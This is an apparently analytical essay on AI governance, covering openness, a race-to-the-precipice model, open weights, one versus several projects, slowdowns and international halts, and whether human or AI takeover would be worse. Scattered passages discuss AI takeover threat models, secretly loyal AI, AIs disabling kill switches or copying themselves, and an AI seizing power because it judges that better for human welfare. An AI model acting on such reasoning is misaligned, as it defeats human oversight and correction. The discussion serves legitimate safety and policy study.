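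Bostrom took up the question soon after OpenAI's founders and their critics argued about it. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as possible. He expected openness to speed up AI development, make the race to superintelligent AI more closely contested, and let more outsiders get involved.

Openness could speed up AI development, which would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help other AI research more than safety research. Bostrom thought the loss of time was a fairly weak effect, because a bit more openness would only modestly change when superintelligent AI arrives. He found it harder to tell how an earlier arrival would affect the political problem.

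Bostrom worried more about openness making the race closer. Safety can take time, which was Dr. Good's problem in Alexander's essay, but it can also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AI doubles in efficiency every three months, a developer needs a lead of about 20 months to use the safe AI and still match its closest rival. If AI doubles in efficiency every two weeks, a lead of 13 weeks is enough. A hard takeoff therefore makes it easier for a developer who is well ahead to use a slow but safe AI, but openness makes it less likely that any developer will be well ahead.

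Openness also spreads capability, which should make it harder for one developer to monopolize AI. Who benefits depends on whether computers or ideas are scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, mostly governments and large companies that are already powerful. But if computers are plentiful and superintelligent AI needs only one more idea, openness lets a small group with that idea download everything else instead of having to discover it. Bostrom concludes that openness would make a small group more likely to gain control of the future in that case.

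Outsiders could help with safety in particular. Developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its ability, because an incapable AI soon fails at something. Publishing what AI can do would also show governments when to step in. This openness would make it harder for a company head to seize power, but it might make it easier for a president, since Bostrom expects it to increase the chance of nationalization.

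He therefore favored openness about safety methods, goals and governance, and was much warier of openness about source code. A developer could publish its science early and stop later, as Sutskever suggested to Musk, so early publication isn't a credible promise to share its power.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus *q* builds the first AI, which works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster.

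Every team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *q*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *q* × *e* to the team. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the team has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

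*q* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*

and so

*q* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When μ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team chooses *q* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same *e*, *q* falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, two teams choose complete safety.

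Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
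| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is unskilled cuts precautions to make up for it. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind. With *e* = 1, a leader whose skill is 0.3 above the next team's chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

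More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only the unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

In the model, a working AI counts as a success for the team that built it, whatever the team does with it. The model therefore covers *a*, the chance that the first superintelligent AI obeys, but leaves out *g*, the chance that its operators use it to seize power.

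The model can still represent fear of a malicious rival as enmity. Suppose each team thinks dictatorship is as bad as an AI disaster, and that its rival would become a dictator with probability *e*. With two teams that know nothing about each other's skill or their own, the result is complete safety when *e* is 50% or less, but an *e* of 80% produces a 37.5% chance of disaster. Fear at that level makes misaligned takeover more likely, even if neither team would actually seize power.

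Now suppose any winner with a working AI has a 20% chance of seizing power. With *e* = 1 and nobody knowing any team's skill, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of malicious control from 10% to 4%, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. OpenAI's founders hoped instead that rival AIs would restrain the winner. The model leaves this out because the race ends when one team finishes, which is a reasonable simplification for a hard takeoff but a poor one for a slow takeoff.

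### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The public debate about AI openness is now largely about model weights. In July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that rivaled products from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

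Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organizations signed it, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) notes that OpenAI signed later. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarizes the case. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would give a few providers control over critical technology.

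Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, reports that he also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones.

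Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thought it irrelevant whether such a government released its model's weights. That seems right for malicious control by a government with its own leading AI. A dictator with the best model gains nothing by publishing it, and a ban on using other people's open models wouldn't take away his own.

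*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers release more of a model as they show that doing so is safe. This is more sensible than treating every model alike, but the safety tests have to anticipate how strangers might retrain the model, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

A month after the letter, Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he was now neutral about open weights. He put the best open model about six months behind the closed ones. He explained that in the dispute with OpenAI's founders he had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could run a leading laboratory. AI turned out to need enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

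Open models may be more than six months behind the most powerful AI, because companies don't release their best models immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a takeoff scenario called *AI 2027*, has guessed that new abilities typically exist for three to nine months before a company announces them. If Alexander's six-month figure compares released models, the best open model could be 9 to 15 months behind the best secret one.

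### Does a release six months behind matter?

Suppose a hard takeoff lasts sixteen weeks and AI doubles in efficiency every two weeks. Every open model available during the takeoff would date from before it began, and by the end the leading AI would be more than 250 times as efficient as any of them. Open models would be little use against a usurper who had the leading AI, and they would be unlikely to seize control on their own.

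An online post about *AI 2027* objects that the scenario ignores open models, and argues that an AI doesn't stop being dangerous because a better one exists. If developers are terrified of losing control of a model in 2027, the post argues, people should still worry in 2028, when anyone could run its equivalent without safeguards.

One of the scenario's authors replied that a year "during the intelligence explosion" is "so long that it means irrelevance". By then, many superintelligent AIs with access to American intelligence data would probably find any terrorists using an open model to build a biological weapon. The author wasn't confident about this and agreed that it depends on the speed of takeoff.

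The leading AI can make open models harmless only if it is obedient and its operators use it to watch nearly everyone. An obedient AI used for such surveillance would protect very well against terrorists, but it would also provide most of what a dictator needs. A society that relies on the leading AI in this way may therefore be increasing *g*.

Open models could also shorten any pause. Suppose the leader builds an AI that can automate AI research, then stops to check whether it is safe. About six months later, an open model can do the same research, and anyone with enough chips can start a takeoff. Unless governments prevent this, the leader has at most six months for its checks. An open model can therefore make the first superintelligent AI less likely to obey, even if the open model is never the most capable one.

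If Alexander is right about computing power, only fairly rich companies and governments could do this. But some improvements are cheap. A commenter on the *AI 2027* post mentioned a small open model that became competitive with leading models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, though it was terrible at everything else. AI that could do research might find many more such improvements.

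For the period before a takeoff, Alexander worries more about criminals using open models than about the models taking over. He expects governments to react in time, because AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack would be enough to cause panic. He acknowledges that progress might be so fast that nobody attempts a small attack first. A hard takeoff makes that more likely, but the result would be mass harm by someone using an older model, not control of a superintelligent one.

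### One project or several?

Restricting who can build advanced AI goes further than keeping weights secret. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if Western countries merged their leading AI projects into one.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it should have less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the benefit is as large as it looks. Teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Companies also have reasons to examine each other's AIs and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project could intensify or ease a race with China.

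A merger more clearly raises the risk of concentrated power. Rival companies have the expertise and motive to expose a secret loyalty, and a merger would remove them. A single project wouldn't need to sell its best AI to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent organizations that could resist a president. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first successful project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

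The table below uses invented numbers to compare the options. As before, a disobedient AI takes over 80% of the time.

| | *a* | *g* | Misaligned takeover | Malicious control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| One project with strong outside checks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| One project with few checks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

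In the bottom row, the merger cuts the risk of misaligned takeover by a third but more than triples the risk of malicious control. With these numbers, merging lowers the combined risk only if *g* stays below about 19% in the single project. If alignment is harder, and merging raises *a* from 0.3 to 0.5, that threshold rises to 38%. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have a stronger reason to accept a monopoly.

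Hadshar and Davidson are fairly optimistic about alignment, putting the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. They tentatively conclude that having a single AI project would probably make things worse overall because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and they think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

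Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad because it would cause a race, and that the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he changed his mind because the race is happening anyway and, in the chaos of a takeoff, "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power."

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide its progress from competitors and the public while they use the AI to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that this group wrongly believes is aligned. If it were aligned, the same few people could order it to help them take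 over.

Kokotajlo thinks even plotters would have a reason to tell the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. One who already knew about it, and believed secrecy was protecting the country from China, would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

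If he is right that secrecy damages safety work, a secret monopoly could lose its advantage over several projects. With *a* back at 0.7 and *g* at 0.3, misaligned takeover is as likely as with several projects (24%), and malicious control is three times as likely (21%).

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest AIs can do, but he wants the weights kept away from terrorists. He suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. The company would also publish its argument that the AI is safe and let employees criticize that argument in public without approval.

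The race model gives no general reason to prefer secrecy to this plan. Disaster is less likely in the model when teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, but companies already know a lot about their own. Publishing those abilities moves the teams from the middle column of that table to the right-hand one, where the risk is the same or lower. But publishing can sometimes raise the risk. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, it goes from 33% to 42%. The model also leaves out the extra safety research that Kokotajlo hopes for.

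A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made the better objection that whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, so informing the government may only transfer that power from a company's leaders to the president. If the public knows, other people can object, but they also need a way to enforce their objections.

### Sharing ownership

One way to give other people that power is to make them owners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) studies Intelsat, the international organization that built a global satellite communications system in the 1960s. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but it needed some support from its allies for certain important decisions. Intelsat reached global coverage within five years. Later agreements capped the American share at 40%.

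Will MacAskill turned this into a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain and countries essential for making chips. Members would ban training leading models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment and the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

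Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and no model could run unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock it.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and each country will fear losing power to the others. Suppose the coalition has nine leaders, each with an independent 10% chance of being willing to join a power grab. The chance that at least six are willing is less than one in 10,000. The leaders wouldn't be fully independent, since the United States could threaten or bribe its allies, but a usurper would still have to win over more people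 than in a single democracy.

A hard takeoff would badly strain this arrangement. The founders would have to agree on a new model every few weeks and rely on the project's own AI to explain what they were approving. A usurper might also get quite far through ordinary decisions that the United States could make alone. The kill switches are better suited to a fast takeoff, because one government can act without a vote. They could stop a usurper or a disobedient AI, unless the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switches.

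Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a less drastic arrangement in which one or more companies develop AGI, their host government regulates them, and people and governments around the world are encouraged to buy shares. Rival countries would have less reason to race if they owned part of the winner, which in the race model means a lower *e*. Bostrom also thinks established property law may hold up better than a new institution created for AGI.

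Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer voting rights to be widely distributed. Even then, shareholders would need to stop a chief executive who was already using a superintelligent AI against them.

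### Measures that could lower both risks

Outside audits can help against both failures, but it matters who does them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned that checking AIs for secret loyalties might only shift the risk from one potential usurper to another. A government agency might catch an AI's secret loyalty to the head of a company and then install one to the president. Several auditors who answer to different institutions, including courts and legislatures, would be safer.

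A company can share access to a model without releasing its weights. Researchers can study the model through a monitored connection that the company can cut off, which helps them find signs of misalignment without giving terrorists a permanent copy. Ordinary customers also need access to have any defense against the leader. As one way to prevent a decisive advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading project sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

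This rule would work better than a fixed delay in a hard takeoff. If effective compute doubled every two weeks, a six-month delay could leave rivals thousands of times behind, whereas the tenfold rule would keep them within about seven weeks. The smaller gap would also leave the leader less time to stop for safety tests, so the rule lowers *g* but makes *a* somewhat worse. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable AI. Together, the two rules could keep developers close to each other without letting them all race ahead, as long as no one person controlled the approving body.

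Strong security makes it harder for criminals and foreign governments to steal the weights. It also helps the leading project stay ahead, which leaves more time for testing. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think a government could probably secure several projects well enough. However many projects there are, the rules have to protect the weights from each project's own leaders as well as from outsiders. Otherwise, better security mainly makes it harder for anyone else to find out what those leaders are doing.

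## Does slowing or halting development change which failure is more likely?

If only some developers are allowed to build advanced AI, they could still move quickly or slowly. A leading company could slow down by itself, a government could limit every developer in its country, or several governments could agree to stop at the same level of capability. Each option gives developers more time to make AI obedient, but also changes who has power over it.

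### How much does extra time help?

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of AI takeover under five plans, which differ in how hard governments and companies try to prevent it. The last column of the table gives the value of *c*, the chance of malicious control if no AI takes over, at which the two failures would be equally likely.

| Plan | Who slows down | Chance of AI takeover | *c* needed for a tie |
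|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, for about ten years | 7% | 8% |
| B | The United States, for one to three years | 13% | 15% |
| C | The leading company, for two to nine months | 20% | 25% |
| D | Nobody, but a small team works on safety | 45% | 82% |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone works on safety | 75% | No value is high enough |

The AI Futures Project's guesses for *c*, which count only company heads, range from 2% to 20%. All are far below 82%, so misaligned takeover is much more likely than malicious control under Plan D. Under Plan A, malicious control is more likely if *c* is above 8%.

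Time explains only part of the gap between 7% and 45%, because a world that agreed on a ten-year slowdown would probably also have more careful companies and better-informed governments. Greenblatt doesn't expect that world. A table that Charbel Raphael discusses in a critique gives Plan A a 5% chance of happening and Plan D a 45% chance, which makes the overall chance of AI takeover about 38%.

### A slowdown by the leading developer

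A company that slows down alone can use only the lead it already has. Suppose it is 26 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and AI doubles in efficiency every two weeks. Its AI starts out about 8,000 times as efficient as the rival's. After 18 weeks of testing, its lead is down to eight weeks, and its AI is 16 times as efficient as the rival's.

The pause should raise *a*, the chance that the AI obeys, because the company can test a system that has stopped changing. It may also lower *g*, the chance that operators seize power with an obedient AI, because a close rival can resist. But the pause gives nobody outside the company more oversight. The head of the company could keep using its most capable model during the pause and would decide when it ends. Rivals have no reason to stop, so the pressure to resume grows as they catch up.

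The company also has to decide when to use its lead to slow down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that a company with a short lead may do best to accept some risk of losing control early on, which saves time for the point when people hand the work over to AI. A company with a large lead can pause before that point too. Slowing down early may also shrink the lead very little if Chinese developers depend mostly on leaked American models and algorithms, because they would have to slow down as well.

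### A national limit

A government can make every company in its country slow down, so no domestic rival gains by carrying on, but foreign rivals can still do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

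Greenblatt's Plan B assumes one to three years of extra time, so the government would first have to widen its lead or hold China back. Charbel Raphael objects that competition with China could mean this extra time doesn't exist. Greenblatt's brief reply mentions sabotaging Chinese AI companies, which might work but could also start a war.

A government-run slowdown should also make it harder for a company head to seize power, as the AI Futures Project expects, but only if officials start watching the company early enough. In the group's scenario, the company head has already made the AI secretly loyal by the time officials arrive. The AI then helps persuade the government to move all American computing power into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China, and the president in effect shuts down the head's rivals. The rivals insist on auditing the AI, but by then it is too capable for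 their own AIs to detect its secret loyalty.

A national effort also gives more power to the officials who run it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh points out that leaders could say that they need exclusive access to the best models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down. Marsh uses much the same lettered plans as Greenblatt, and thinks the risk from AI takeover and human takeover is roughly half as high under an international agreement as under a national plan.

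As a safeguard, Marsh recommends a joint committee of Congress that could summon the heads of AI companies. Members of Congress have different views, and a new president can't replace them. Marsh accepts that more AI expertise in government could also help a president take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback, partly because the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant". That resistance would weaken if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

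### How an international halt would work

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop AI development well short of superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

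Governments could enforce these limits because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and spies. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data center.

Controlling chips isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which might be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of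 thousands of people have the necessary skills.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown with a planned end that delays superintelligent AI from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China set a shared ceiling on AI ability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. They keep these AIs in guarded data centers and use them to work out how to align stronger ones.

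Both proposals would give developers years for testing and leave no country with an official lead. They would also let each government check what happens in the other's data centers. A company head or president who wanted to train a secretly loyal AI would then have to hide the plot from a rival government as well as from colleagues.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the dangers of a halt and three alternatives. One of these dangers is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

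| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build superintelligent AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate lock-in above loss of control only in the halt scenario. These ratings are judgments, and lock-in is a broader category than malicious control. Still, even though they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligent AI soon, they see dictatorship or something similar as the largest remaining danger in the scenario they prefer.

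Governments are far from such an agreement. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but it sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year as the target for developing a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported.

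### Racing with China

Many people who oppose a slowdown fear that China would win. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race with China would be dangerous in three ways, the first being that the United States might lose.

The second danger is war. Countries can't measure each other's AI as easily as they can count each other's missiles, so each might think it would win a war. A country that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before the rival gained a decisive advantage. Either side might also let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because people would be too slow.

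The third danger is that humanity loses control of AI. A race leaves less time and money for alignment, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, since they don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start.

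The best argument for racing is that a slowdown doesn't bind a rival who refuses to join it. If that rival is a dictatorship, its obedient AI would serve a ruler who already faces few checks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues discuss, feared that superintelligent AI could make totalitarian rule last. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could spend part of its lead on alignment and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Marsh adds that improving America's prospects in a race worsens China's, which gives China more reason to accept a deal.

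This is a strong argument against stopping alone for longer than the lead lasts, but only if the winner's AI is likely to obey. Suppose American operators with an obedient AI would seize power 10% of the time, and the rival's operators would do so 80% of the time. Letting the rival win then raises the chance of malicious control by 63 percentage points if *a* is 0.9, but by only 7 points if *a* is 0.1, because in that case whoever wins usually loses control of the AI.

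The argument is weaker against a joint slowdown. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's plan also seems to work only if China doesn't attack first and the United States can then, with tolerable losses, force China to accept American rules or overthrow its government. Marsh notes that a bigger American lead could make a deal less likely if the United States is the side reluctant to make one.

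Some people want to compete with China without racing to superintelligent AI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, treats these as two separate races and says the United States must dominate the first "without triggering disaster in the second." A hard takeoff would make them difficult to separate, because an AI built to win the first race might start improving itself.

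Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research even with rivals, since no country wants another to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would make misaligned takeover less likely whoever wins. But it would also give an authoritarian rival a more obedient AI, much as those devices help leaders keep control of their own weapons.

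### Who enforces the limit?

Any limit on AI gives power to the people who enforce it. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern MIRI's proposed agreement. Member governments would track chips and researchers, and if sanctions failed, they could disrupt other countries' AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligent AI, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

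That seems right while the halt lasts, because a government with chip inspectors is much less powerful than one with a superintelligent AI. But the halt is supposed to end eventually, and the governments on the council would then have great influence over who builds superintelligent AI and whom it obeys. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might require a solution to power concentration before lifting the restrictions, but the leaders judging the solution could be the ones who would benefit from a bad one.

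A halt also holds back developers who comply, while careless or malicious ones may continue in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If it succeeded, no one else would have a comparable AI to resist it. Daniel Kokotajlo's objections to secrecy would also apply, so control by a misaligned AI and control by a malicious human would both be more likely than in an open project.

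Treaties can also collapse. Alexander notes that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt on AI collapsed while countries still had their chips, they could start racing again almost immediately, which might lead to the hard takeoff the halt was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could delay a restart by a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

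Under the AI Futures Project's plan, AI would eventually serve as a check on usurpers. Once people are very sure that it is aligned, perhaps around 2040, AI would control the nuclear missiles while humans continued to make policy. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse. This would lower *g*. But if the AI were misaligned after all, people would have given it much of the power it needed to take over.

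### A slowdown in numbers

The table below combines these effects using invented numbers. The slowdown raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.9. In every row, a disobedient AI takes control 80% of the time.

| | *a* | *g* | Misaligned takeover | Malicious control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Slowdown, operators no more or less constrained | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
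| Slowdown with strong outside checks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Slowdown that gives its enforcers too much power | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the slowdown only makes the AI more likely to be obedient. Misaligned takeover falls from 32% to 8%, while malicious control rises from 12% to 18% because malicious people are more likely to have an obedient AI to misuse. Malicious control is now the likelier failure, since *a* has passed the threshold of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The chance of either failure still falls, from 44% to 26%.

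Outside checks that halve *g* make malicious control less likely than it was without a slowdown, though it remains slightly more likely than misaligned takeover. In the bottom row, the enforcers gain so much power that the slowdown raises the combined risk. With these numbers, the slowdown lowers that risk as long as *g* stays below 40%, twice its original value.

A secret project makes the slowdown less effective. Suppose the slowdown in the second row comes with a 10% chance that a secret project builds superintelligent AI first, and that this project has an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 0.8. The chance of misaligned takeover is then 11%, and the chance of malicious control is 20%. The combined risk is 31%, still well below the 44% without a slowdown. The slowdown would raise the combined risk only if the secret project had more than a one in three chance of finishing first.

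## Should the more likely failure get more attention?

The less likely failure can deserve more attention if it would be worse, if few people are working on it, or if it is easier to prevent. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are, and likelihood is only part of scale.

### Neglect

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on the risk that AI will concentrate power in very few hands, and even fewer who do so full time. An extra person usually makes more difference in a small field, because nobody has yet done the most useful work. As a rough model, suppose the benefit of adding one person to a field is proportional to

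probability × severity / number of people already working on it

Suppose also that AI takeover has a 20% chance and 1,000 people working on it, while human takeover has a 10% chance, is a tenth as bad and has 40 people working on it. The results are 0.2 × 1 / 1,000 = 0.0002 for AI takeover and 0.1 × 0.1 / 40 = 0.00025 for human takeover. The next person would do slightly more good by working on human takeover, although it is half as likely and much less bad.

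But a field can also be small because there isn't much useful work to do. 80,000 Hours thinks it's hard to tell how solvable this problem is, because so few people have tried. It also warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, unless they are well placed to help.

### Would a human ruler be worse?

"A tenth as bad" is a controversial guess. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson leans towards the opposite view, that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

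He starts from the claim that AI will probably meet human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behavior.

Davidson compares the AI that would seize power with the human who would. This is a better comparison than the average AI with the average human, because most people would never seize the world. Each is probably worse than average for its kind, and how much worse depends on how widely values vary within that kind.

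The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The average person's values score 0, higher scores are better, and the scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. Anyone, human or AI, who scores below −2 seizes power if they can.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
| Humans, if values vary little | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
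| Humans, if values vary as much as AI's | 0 | 3 | 25% | −3.8 |

The average AI is better than the average human in both comparisons. If human values vary little, the AI that seizes power is still worse than the human who does, because AI values include more extreme cases. If human values vary as much as AI values, the human who seizes power is slightly worse. Davidson thinks people know much less about the values of future AI than about human values, which favors the human. But he also thinks that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that a human usurper would probably be self-obsessed and manipulative.

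He doesn't think a single cutoff is quite right, either. Whether someone seizes power depends more on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values. An AI that cares about human welfare, for example, might take over because it expects to promote that welfare better than humans would.

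### Cruelty, competence and alien goals

Davidson expects humans to be more likely than AI to do harm out of sadism or revenge. An AI that wanted paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to torture anyone. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries about fanatical ideologies as well as malevolent personalities, and a fanatic might want to punish unbelievers forever. Davidson sees some hope, though, because many rulers are brutal out of fear of losing power or desire for other people's wealth, and a ruler with secure power and almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to be.

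Davidson also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI would, for instance in handling threats. This seems less important than he suggests, because the ruler would have a superintelligent adviser. He accepts that a human who followed the AI's advice would do equally well, so the danger is mainly that the ruler would ignore it.

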